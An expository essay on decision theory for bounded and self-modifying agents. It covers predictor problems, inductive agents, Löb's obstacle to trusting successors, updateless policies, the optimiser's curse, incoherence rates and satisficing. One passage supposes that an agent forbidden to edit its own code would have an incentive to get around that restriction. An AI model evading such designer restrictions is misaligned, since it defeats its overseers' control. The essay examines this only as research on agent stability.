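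The buyer could protect himself by being unpredictable, but a deterministic program cannot do this if the seller has read its source code. If the buyer has a coin, the seller can watch for a toss and empty both boxes whenever the buyer makes one.

The functional theory has a different difficulty, which matters more for a guarantee. If a decision procedure outputs "one box" on some input, it does so by logical necessity. Asking what would have happened had it output "two boxes" is like asking what would follow if 7 + 5 were 13. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, but calls the problem technical, since mathematicians already reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that the theory would need something like a formal theory of logical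 causality. Without one, it isn't settled what following the functional theory would mean in some problems, so a designer can't guarantee that an agent follows it in every problem.

### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions. In each round, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It learns only from the rewards it receives, which lie between 0 and 1. This avoids the question of what reward an untaken option would have given.

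The agent has a list of hypotheses. Each is a program that recommends an option in every round and promises a reward for taking it, such as 0.9 for taking a bet. An agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two criteria.

It must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ the reward, then the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

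must fall to zero or below as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

The agent must also have a good reason for rejecting a hypothesis, which it does in any round where the hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must keep testing that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in these tests must fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

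Each criterion is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Meeting both criteria is much harder. Suppose the agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer every day. The hypothesis "take the safe option, and you will get 0.5" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, its estimates are therefore at least 0.5. Since it mustn't overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 0.5, which requires taking the safe option almost every time.

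A program can meet both criteria by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one with a poor record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. For example, the $i$th hypothesis can receive $1/(n i^2)$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis then receives an infinite total over all rounds, but the combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

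In the earlier choice between 60p and a ticket on a remote digit of pi, for example, suppose each day's ticket is on a new digit. The first hypothesis recommends the 60p and promises 0.6, and the second recommends the ticket and promises 0.9. The first breaks even whenever it wins. To beat it, the second must bid at least 0.6 for a ticket that pays 0.5 on average, so it loses at least 0.1 per test on average. Its allowance over a million rounds is only about 3.6. If the digits behave like coin tosses, that covers about 36 tests on average, and the agent takes the 60p in almost all the other rounds.

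### What these agents can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this example is typical. If the agent can quickly identify an option with a known minimum reward in each round, its average reward in the limit will be at least the average of those minimums. The same is true, with means in place of minimums, for options whose rewards nobody can predict with the available computation, like the digits of pi. These results guarantee compliance in the limit, and they also protect the agent in the long run from schemes that extract its money.

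The agent can learn from every hypothesis that stays within a given limit on computing time, but its auction needs slightly more time than that limit, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. No agent can do without the extra time. If one could, a hypothesis would have time to run the agent's own program, compute its choice, and predict a reward of 1 for choosing something else. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it, because it would never do what the hypothesis recommends. The proof assumes that the agent keeps facing real choices and keeps estimating its reward at less than 1.

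When two such agents play against each other, the theory allows many outcomes. Consider a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets the following payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Either player can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. Two of these agents can settle on practically any pattern of play that gives each an average payoff above 1. They might almost always cooperate and get nearly 2 each, but one might instead defect in 40% of rounds while the other always cooperates, which gives them 2.4 and 1.2. Good outcomes are therefore possible but not guaranteed. The proof also relies on a contrived setup in which one agent plays as harmfully as it can whenever the other tests a rival hypothesis.

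In Newcomb's problem, these agents usually learn to take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends, though they don't use its conditional probabilities. After enough rounds, hypotheses that predict a reward of nearly a million for taking one box will have been right on average, and those that predict as much for taking both will have run out of wealth.

Many theories of learning use a different standard, minimising regret, which is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward another option would have given. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, an agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75, but the second would have given it 1. An agent that always takes the second option gets 0.25 and would have got the same from the first. The second agent therefore has no regret, although its reward is a third of the first agent's.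 This is a strong argument against judging predicted agents by regret, at least for anyone who cares about the reward.

The main weakness is that, as with logical induction, the guarantees hold only in the limit. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round. According to the paper, probably no theory could determine how best to spend, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. A designer who looks for a bounded-optimal program instead may face the same paradoxes if something predicts her choice of program.

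### Options the agent never takes

An agent can't rely on simply maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's prices as probabilities, because it may never find out that it was wrong about an option it doesn't take.

Suppose an agent can take either a £5 note or a £10 note. She estimates the value of each option from the prices of conditional bets, which are called off if their condition is false. A trader with most of the market's wealth bets that if she takes the £10, she will get nothing. This pushes the expected value of taking the £10 down to zero, so she takes the £5. The bet is then called off, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day. The agent can keep taking the £5 forever while her prices still meet the logical induction criterion.

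She could prevent this by taking each note occasionally, perhaps once every hundred days, whatever the prices are. The trader would then lose its bets. But some options are too dangerous to try even once, and trying an option occasionally may not show what would happen if she took it regularly.

Suppose she also receives £100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor assigns to her taking the £5. The predictor can't tell on which days she will experiment, so on any given day taking the £10 leaves her £5 better off, and she learns to take it almost always. The predictor learns this too, and she ends up with about £11 a day, whereas an agent who almost always took the £5 would get about £104. She calculates conditional probabilities as an evidential agent would, but her experiments have led her to choose as a causal agent would.

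### A theory that recommends its own replacement

An agent may have reason to change its decision theory, whichever one it starts with. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their story of the two boxes by one day. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will follow the causal theory on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

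If he could rewrite his own decision procedure, he would have another solution. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a causal agent that is about to play the prisoner's dilemma above against an exact copy of itself. The agent gets 1 if it changes nothing, because both players defect. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it will always cooperate, the copy will cooperate too, and the agent gets 2. Under the causal theory, the agent should therefore rewrite itself to stop following that theory.

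The timing matters because once the copy exists, the agent regards the copy's behaviour as something it can't affect. Rewriting itself to cooperate would then only reduce its payoff, so it defects. The copying changes what the agent thinks it can influence, but not what it wants.

For the same reason, a causal agent that can rewrite itself doesn't become a functional one. Suppose a researcher obtains the agent's original code and considers releasing a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse, and a researcher who foresaw this from the original code would not release the virus. But by the causal theory, nothing the agent does now affects what the researcher deduces from the old code. If he releases the virus, refusing will cost the agent $50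 million more than paying. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to stop somebody else from making the change.

Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. This may be a reasonable view of rationality, but it is a problem for a designer who wants the agent to follow one theory permanently. An agent that follows causal decision theory and can edit its own code may have good reason, by the theory's own standards, to stop following it. The designer could forbid such editing, but she would then be relying on her ability to keep the agent away from its code, and the agent would have an incentive to get around the restriction.

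### Trusting a successor

An agent that approves of its own theory still has to make sure that any new version of itself will reason soundly. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only when they can prove that it meets some condition. They found that such agents have trouble trusting successors as strong as themselves, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

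Suppose a program controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that this is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't check every decision the new program will make, so it needs a general principle that whenever $T$ proves an action safe, the action is safe. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement $X$,

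$$\text{if } T \vdash \big(\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X\big), \text{ then } T \vdash X.$$

Here $T \vdash X$ means that $T$ proves $X$, and $\mathrm{Prov}(X)$ is the statement, inside $T$, that a proof of $X$ exists. Let $X$ be "opening every gate during a flood is safe". If $T$ could prove that $\mathrm{Prov}(X)$ implies $X$, it could prove $X$ itself, whether or not $X$ is true. A program that could prove this implication for every statement could therefore prove every action safe. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't prove that its proofs of a statement are reliable unless it can already prove the statement.

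The program can trust a successor that uses a suitably weaker proof system, but if this continues, each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that avoid this decline. Both produce an infinite sequence of agents, each of which can justify activating the next, without their deductive power ever falling below a set level. The paper also suggests letting the successor think but not act. In a program that edits itself, this could mean protecting some parts of the code from any change, which limits what the agent can improve. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the usual logical rules for knowledge and belief, which lead to contradictions when an agent reasons about itself.

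Because of Löb's theorem, an agent can even misjudge her present options. Suppose a program can take a £5 note or a £10 note. It takes the £5 if it can prove the statement "If I take the £5, I get £5, and if I take the £10, I get nothing", and otherwise it takes the £10. If the statement is provable, the program takes the £5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The program can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, so the program takes the £5. (The argument needs a version of the theorem for proof searches of limited length.) A program that acts against any proof about its own action avoids this problem but has others, according to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020).

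Agents that use probabilities may avoid the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. A logical inductor, for example, comes to trust its later beliefs without a proof that they are sound. But this trust develops only in the limit, and it applies to beliefs, not to the choices a successor will make.

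A separate difficulty is that an agent generally can't foresee the choices of a more capable successor. If you could predict every move of a chess program, for example, you could play as well as it does. Demski and colleagues follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in requiring any account of trust to allow for this limit. The agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor decides.

Another approach is to test successors instead of proving anything about them. Some coding agents edit their own code, and their developers build on the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. These benchmarks are even weaker evidence about which decision theory later generations will follow, since they don't test for that.

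### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent would be more likely to keep following a theory that always recommended what she would have wanted to commit to in advance. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is based on this idea. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once she has seen heads, paying only loses her $10, so both causal and evidential agents refuse. An updateless agent pays, without having to rewrite herself or make a binding promise, because she follows the policy that was best by her beliefs before the toss.

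Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their simplest theorem assumes only that the agent's results depend on what it does, not on how its code produces that behaviour. But the agent has to choose its whole policy at once. With 20 yes-or-no observations and two actions, there are about a million situations and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ policies, so no real agent could compare them all.

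A more realistic agent chooses an action only when a situation arises, so its choices may not be coordinated. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice. It knows which press it is making, but it forgets the first press before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it will press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Pressing green both times pays more, so the agent has a reason to modify itself.

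The theorem for this second kind of agent therefore assumes that no such coordination problems arise. It also limits each modification to a single future choice. The most demanding assumption is that the agent knows how good its best future action will be before it knows what the action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, allows some error in this estimate and shows that the guarantee weakens by the same amount. If the agent can be wrong by 0.1, the theorem rules out only modifications that look better by more than 0.1. For lasting stability, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

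These theorems assume that the agent has sensible beliefs to return to, which an agent with limited computation may not have. Suppose the predictor uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is 1, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it is 0, the predictor pays her the $100, provided she would have paid had it been 1. Before calculating anything, she gives each value a probability of 50%, so she would like to commit to paying. Then she computes the digit, finds that it is 1 and no longer wants to pay. Her earlier plan now looks like a mistake, although nothing in the world has changed and she has only thought for longer.

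To stick to that plan, she would have to ignore the result of her own calculation. This is sometimes right, but it can't be a general rule, because a logical inductor's early beliefs may be nonsense. Demski and colleagues suggest that the agent should ignore information only when the predictor ignores it too. In their example, the coin is biased, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers what she would do after those same tosses, she should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses she might have seen, she should pay regardless of which ones she saw.

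They don't yet know how to extend this to the results of computation, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking. For now, the agent with the digit of pi has no general rule for when to commit. Committing after a second's thought may bind her to a plan based on nonsense, but if she thinks for an hour, she may learn the digit before she commits.

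## Which approximations preserve which parts of rational behaviour

Most everyday decisions involve no predictor, but an agent still has to make them using rough estimates of what her options are worth. Camara's trilemma shows that she sometimes has to give up either consistency or good results. Which one she gives up depends partly on how she makes and stores her estimates.

Suppose three restaurants, Ash, Birch and Cedar, are worth 10, 9 and 8 to an agent who can estimate each value to within 1.5. She could estimate each restaurant once and write the numbers in a table. If her estimates are 8.6 for Ash, 9.1 for Birch and 8 for Cedar, she will always choose Birch over Ash and Ash over Cedar. Her choices can't form a cycle, because they follow the order of three fixed numbers. But she loses 1 every time she chooses between Ash and Birch, and rereading the table won't correct the error.

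Alternatively, she could make new estimates for every comparison. On Monday she chooses Ash over Birch, and on Tuesday Birch over Cedar. On Wednesday she happens to estimate Ash at 8.7 and Cedar at 9.2, so she chooses Cedar over Ash. Her choices form a cycle, although the first two were right and, in the third, Cedar is worth only 2 less than Ash.

Suppose the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. Both methods then have the same expected loss, because each puts Ash and Birch in the wrong order with probability 2/9. But over 100 choices between Ash and Birch, she has a 22% chance of losing 100 with the table and otherwise loses nothing. With new estimates, she will almost certainly lose around 22. New estimates will also produce a cycle about 8% of the time when she compares all three pairs.

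The agent's cycle is incoherent even though it is spread over three days, because she wants the same things on Wednesday as on Monday and only her errors have changed. This differs from the transitivity experiments discussed in *Bounded Rationality*, which points out that people who choose differently on different days may simply have changed their minds. A trader who keeps offering the agent swaps for a small fee will collect it whenever her errors favour the other restaurant.

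### How much an error can cost

Both methods have the same worst case in a single choice. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of option $a$ and $\hat V(a)$ an estimate within $e$ of it. If $a^*$ is the best option and $a$ is the one with the highest estimate, then

$$V(a^*) - e \;\le\; \hat V(a^*) \;\le\; \hat V(a) \;\le\; V(a) + e,$$

so she loses at most $2e$, however many options she has. This is the same bound as for a coarse description of the world. If she can't find the highest estimate but only one within $\epsilon$ of it, she loses at most $2e + \epsilon$. In either case she needs estimates with a guaranteed error, which no feasible method can provide for every problem unless P = NP.

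Errors can add up when decisions follow one another. Suppose rewards at each step count for $g$ times as much as those at the step before, and the agent has an estimate, within $e$, of the best total she can get from each state. She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus $g$ times the estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, show how much this can cost her. Her estimate for each action is off by at most $ge$, so one choice loses at most $2ge$. She then arrives in another state, where she may lose again. If $L$ is the largest loss from any state, then $L \le 2ge + gL$, which gives

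$$L \;\le\; \frac{2ge}{1-g}.$$

With $g = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the loss can reach 1.98, or 198 times the error. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, so a loss of 1.98 is about 2% of that total.

She can lose that much. Suppose she could switch to a cheaper energy supplier for free, and staying with the old one costs 0.0198 more a month. She overrates being with the old supplier by 0.01 and underrates being with the new one by the same amount. After discounting, these errors exactly cancel the extra monthly cost, so staying looks as good as switching. She may therefore stay forever, making extra payments with a discounted total of 1.98.

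To use the bound, she has to know $e$, which requires knowing the true values. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* replace $e$ with something she can calculate. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in any state's estimate when she plans one step further. Then $e$ is at most $\delta/(1-g)$, and substituting this into the bound gives $2g\delta/(1-g)^2$. For $\delta = 0.01$, that is 198, which guarantees nothing because the total can't exceed 100. This bound is looser than necessary. The best possible values and the values her policy achieves are both within $\delta/(1-g)$ of her estimates, so they differ by at most $2\delta/(1-g)$, which is 2 for the same $\delta$. But to find $\delta$ she has to check every state, which is infeasible in large problems.

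She can also have a small loss without coming close to succeeding. Singh and Yee point out that if the only reward is for reaching a goal, strong discounting can give a policy that never gets there almost the same value as one that does. For example, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth less than 0.007 at $g = 0.99$. A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal has to account for this when choosing the rewards and the discounting.

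### The optimiser's curse

An agent whose estimates are right on average will still tend to be disappointed, because the option with the highest estimate is usually one it has overrated. When every option is worth 0 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, 2022).

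The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper that named the optimiser's curse, report simulations with three options. The expected disappointment is 0.85 if all three are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 if they are two apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two, so the curse is more persistent than it first seemed.)

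The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the agent's decision isn't bad, even though she is too optimistic about its value. This holds if she does nothing with the valuation, but in a longer plan it may affect an earlier choice. Suppose she can take a sure payoff of 1 or enter a market with ten options, each really worth 0. When she estimates the ten values and picks the highest, the market looks worth 1.54 on average, so she will often enter it and miss the sure payoff. The post's example is a tree in which chance decides which of many choices she will face. Averaging over the branches doesn't remove the bias, because she is too optimistic about each one.

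The Bayesian remedy is to move each estimate towards what is normal for options of its kind. Suppose the true values of such options follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and her estimate $v$ is unbiased, with a normal error of variance $\tau^2$. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,\mu \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,v.$$

For example, projects may be worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A careful study, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5, puts one project at 62. A rough guess, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20, puts another at 70. The corrected values are 59.6 and 54, so the agent should choose the first. When errors differ in size, uncorrected estimates can lead to a worse choice as well as disappointment.

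If her assumptions about the distributions are right, the option she picks is worth, on average, what she expects. She still assigns one number to each option, so her preferences remain transitive. The distributions are hard to learn from experience, however, because she never finds out what the rejected options were worth. In a simulation by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, general overoptimism in the estimates caused 44% of the disappointment, but an ordinary regression on only the chosen options gave an estimate of 100%.

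They then applied a method that also uses the rejected options to 5,610 highway projects in California. The state had usually accepted the lowest bid, and the projects cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. They estimated that about 24% of this overrun came from bids being too low in general, and the rest from selecting the lowest one. An official who saw only the overruns might have blamed the contractors for the full amount.

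*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the aim. The aims it distinguishes include estimating the value of the chosen option accurately and keeping the loss from wrong choices small.

### Degrees of incoherence

Correcting estimates improves the agent's decisions, but it doesn't measure how far her beliefs are from coherence. The usual Dutch book test shows only whether they are coherent. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) measures the degree of incoherence by dividing the loss a bookmaker can guarantee the agent by the size of the bets he needs. The largest ratio he can achieve is the rate of incoherence.

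The man who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 loses £2 on two £10 tickets that cost him £6 each. Dividing this loss by the total stakes of £20 gives a rate of 0.1, and dividing by the larger of the two stakes gives 0.2. We could also measure each bet by the most he could lose on it, which is £6, or the most the seller could lose, which is £4. Dividing by the total or the larger of these amounts gives rates from 0.17 to 0.5 for the same two beliefs. A rate therefore has no meaning without its measure, and we can only compare rates that use the same one.

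Some of the measures also give odd results. Suppose someone will pay £1.01 for a pound coin. If we divide his guaranteed loss by the most he could lose, his rate is 1, the same as if he paid £2, because in both cases he is certain to lose the maximum. Dividing by the stakes gives the more sensible rates of 0.01 and 1.

A lower rate is useful only if the agent gains something by it. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022), proved that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make beliefs more accurate. The agent finds the nearest coherent beliefs, by a suitable measure of distance, and moves straight towards them. We can measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

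| Rain, no rain | Sure loss on two £1 tickets | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6 | 20p | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 10p | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Moving halfway to (0.5, 0.5) makes the man harder to exploit and more accurate, whether or not it rains. If he moves to (0.1, 0.9) instead, he becomes fully coherent but much less accurate if it rains. His accuracy therefore depends on how he becomes coherent. An agent with many beliefs may be unable to find the nearest coherent ones, because even checking a long list of beliefs for consistency is intractable.

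Approximate coherence can also disappear when the agent learns something. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) argues that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent less coherent. For example, suppose she gives 12% to "strong wind and rain", 10% to "strong wind without rain" and 20% to "strong wind". The parts add up to 22%, so she is out by two percentage points. When she learns that the wind is strong, she divides both parts by 0.20 and gets 60% for rain and 50% for no rain. These add up to 110%, so she is now out by ten points. Her error would grow even more if the news had been less likely, because she would divide by a smaller number.

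Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) reply to Savage in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* by proposing these rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. This works fairly well for the binary digit of pi. If the agent prices the ticket at 50p, her rate of incoherence, measured against the stake, is 0.5 whichever value the digit has. At any other price it could be higher. But by the same reasoning she should price a ticket on "this decimal digit is a 7" at 50p rather than 10p, because the rate doesn't depend on how often 7s occur.

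Greater coherence may even lead to worse choices. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone buying a car with an automatic transmission. If she compares prices first and looks at safety only when the prices are equal, her choices are transitive, but she will buy a dangerous car to save a dollar. A better rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000. Now suppose she compares these cars:

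| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

She chooses A over B and B over C for safety, then C over A because it is $1,200 cheaper, so the better rule has produced a cycle. The paper claims only that bounded agents often face this tradeoff. An agent with just two features to consider could avoid it by deciding how many dollars a star is worth and adding up the scores. The example is more convincing for choices with dozens of features, where working out all the exchange rates might take more time than the choice is worth.

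### Choosing from samples

An agent who can't calculate a probability can often imagine or simulate some cases and count. Suppose she simulates tomorrow's weather ten times and it rains in six of the simulations. If she uses the same ten for every question, she will give rain 60% and no rain 40%, which is consistent because proportions of a single list always obey the laws of probability. If she runs ten new simulations for no rain, six of them may well be dry. She would then give both rain and no rain 60%, which a bookmaker can exploit.

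The same is true of preferences. If she scores every option on the same simulated cases, she has a fixed table of values and can't choose in a cycle. The disadvantage is also the same, because she keeps whatever errors the sample contains. If a flood has a 5% chance of happening, ten simulations will miss it about 60% of the time. She would then treat a flood as impossible in every decision, even though her beliefs would be coherent.

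A larger sample gives her a real guarantee. For $m$ options with utilities between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality implies that

$$n = \frac{\ln(2m/\alpha)}{2e^2}$$

simulations are enough to put every estimate within $e$ of the truth, except with probability $\alpha$. With ten options, $e = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, she needs about 1,520, and then her choice is within 0.1 of the best. This number doesn't depend on how many states the world could be in. But she has to be able to draw cases with the right probabilities given what she has observed, which can be as hard as exact inference. And if she has $2^{100}$ options, the formula asks for only some 15,000 simulations, but she still can't score every option.

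In 2014, the psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues argued that very small samples can be surprisingly good. Suppose exactly one of two options is right, and the chance $p$ that it is the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent who draws one sample picks the first option with probability $p$, so she is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Averaged over all values of $p$, this is

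$$\int_0^1 \big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big)\,dp = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac23.$$

The best rule is to calculate $p$ and pick the likelier option, which is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, or 3/4 on average. A single sample raises her average accuracy from 1/2, for a blind guess, to 2/3, and unlimited computation would add only another 1/12. If she takes the majority vote of three samples, she is right 70% of the time, and with five about 71%. If each sample takes as long as carrying out the choice, she gets more right answers per hour with one sample than with three.

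This result assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose an action gains 1 with a probability of 99% and loses 1,000 otherwise, so its expected value is about −9. An agent who draws one sample and acts if it shows a gain will act 99% of the time. To decide well with few samples, she would have to sample the large losses more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling.

Theories also differ on what such an agent's preferences are. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but changes her order to Xi'an noodles when she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles. On one theory, from Andrew Howes and colleagues, she has fixed preferences but can observe them only through noisy samples, and the easy comparison between the two noodle dishes suggests to her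 that she likes Xi'an noodles more than she thought. On another, which Aronowitz adapts from Icard, she has no hidden ranking, and her preferences just are her tendencies to draw one sample or another.

The two theories can use the same equations and predict the same orders, but they differ on how she is rational. In the first, her preferences are consistent but her choices sometimes fail to reflect them, while in the second, her choices always reflect her preferences, which don't form a consistent ranking. Aronowitz argues that neither the ideal theory nor brain data can easily settle this, because decision theory was never about an agent's inner workings.

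That is a serious problem for anyone measuring how closely people follow expected utility theory. It seems less serious for a designer who has written down the utilities she wants a machine to maximise, because she can measure its losses against those, whatever we call its internal states. But she can't recover the utilities from the machine's behaviour alone, since behaviour that fits one assignment of preferences will also fit the other.

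### Paying for information

Economists have a related model in which choice is random because attention is costly. Suppose an agent would pick option $a$ with probability $q(a)$ if she paid no attention to its value. She can move to other probabilities $p(a)$, but this costs her $\lambda$ for each unit of information. She maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,V(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

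At the best $p$, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another. This means that $V(a) - \lambda \ln\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$ must be the same for every option, which gives the exponential formula

$$p(a) = \frac{q(a)\,e^{V(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b q(b)\,e^{V(b)/\lambda}}.$$

If two options are worth 1 and 0 and an agent starts out equally likely to pick either, it picks the better one 73% of the time when $\lambda = 1$ and 88% when $\lambda = 0.5$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this rises towards 100%.

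The formula guarantees that her expected loss, compared with always choosing the best option $a^*$, is at most $\lambda \ln(1/q(a^*))$. This is the information penalty for choosing $a^*$ with certainty, and the formula's choice probabilities do at least as well as that choice after penalties are subtracted. With ten options, equal starting probabilities and $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound is 0.23.

Equal starting probabilities give too much weight to an option that is counted twice. Suppose a commuter values the car and the bus equally, so she takes each half the time. The company then paints half of its red buses blue. If she counts red and blue buses as separate options, each of the three gets a third, so she takes the bus two thirds of the time even though only the colour has changed. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay largely solved this problem in 2015 by deriving the starting probabilities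 from the agent's own optimal behaviour. Exact duplicates then share the probability that one of them would have had alone. She has to know that they are duplicates, though, so the solution depends on her having a good description of her options.

Calculating these probabilities from the formula also saves no computation, because a program that has worked out $V(a)$ for every option has already done enough work to pick the best one. The model describes how an agent behaves when information is hard to obtain, but doesn't specify how a machine could produce that behaviour with little computation.

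### Stopping at good enough

Satisficing, by contrast, is a procedure that saves work directly. Suppose five flats, A to E, are worth 6, 9, 7, 3 and 4 to an agent. She goes through them in that fixed order and takes the first one worth at least 5, or the best she has seen if none is.

Whichever flats are available, she takes the one that comes first in the ranking A, B, C, E, D. She therefore looks like someone maximising a preference, and her choices never form a cycle. But the ranking puts a flat worth 6 above one worth 9 only because she looks at the worse one first, so an observer who inferred her values from her choices would get them wrong.

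A single ranking can explain her choices, whatever values she gives the flats, as long as her threshold and the search order stay fixed. The flats that reach the threshold rank in the order she searches them, and the others rank below them by value. If a website shuffles the flats, she may choose A over B today and B over A tomorrow. If she raises her threshold to 8 when the menu is longer, she will choose A from A and B, but B from A, B and C. No single ranking can explain that, because adding C doesn't change how a ranking orders A and B. Even a fixed ranking of flats doesn't show that she maximises expected utility when the options are risky.

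She may still do well by her own values. If no option can be worth more than $M$ and her threshold is $T$, her choice is worth at most $M - T$ less than the best option, not counting the time and effort of looking. With a threshold of 8 out of 10, the difference is at most 2. If nothing reaches the threshold, she looks at the whole list and takes the best option, so this limit still holds.

In one simple case, satisficing is the best anyone could do. Suppose new flats keep coming, each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and looking at one costs $c$. If she already has an offer worth $T$, another look will improve it by $(1-T)^2/2$ on average. She should stop when this equals the cost, so the best threshold is

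$$T = 1 - \sqrt{2c}.$$

With $c = 0.02$, she should take the first flat worth at least 0.8. On average, she will look at five flats, spend 0.1 and get a flat worth 0.9. She has to know the distribution to set this threshold, and Selten's agent in an unfamiliar situation doesn't know it.

The table below lists when each method meets each standard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method complies exactly in every problem, so the first column describes narrower sets of problems. The greedy rule is the one from Camara's trilemma.

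| Method | Exact compliance | As-if compliance | Near-optimality | Compliance in the limit | Bounded optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed estimates, each within $e$ | If the best option always leads by more than $2e$ | Yes, if risky options get the average of their outcomes' values | Loses at most $2e$ per choice, or $2ge/(1-g)$ when planning | If she keeps revising them and $e$ shrinks to zero | If better estimates would cost more than they gain |
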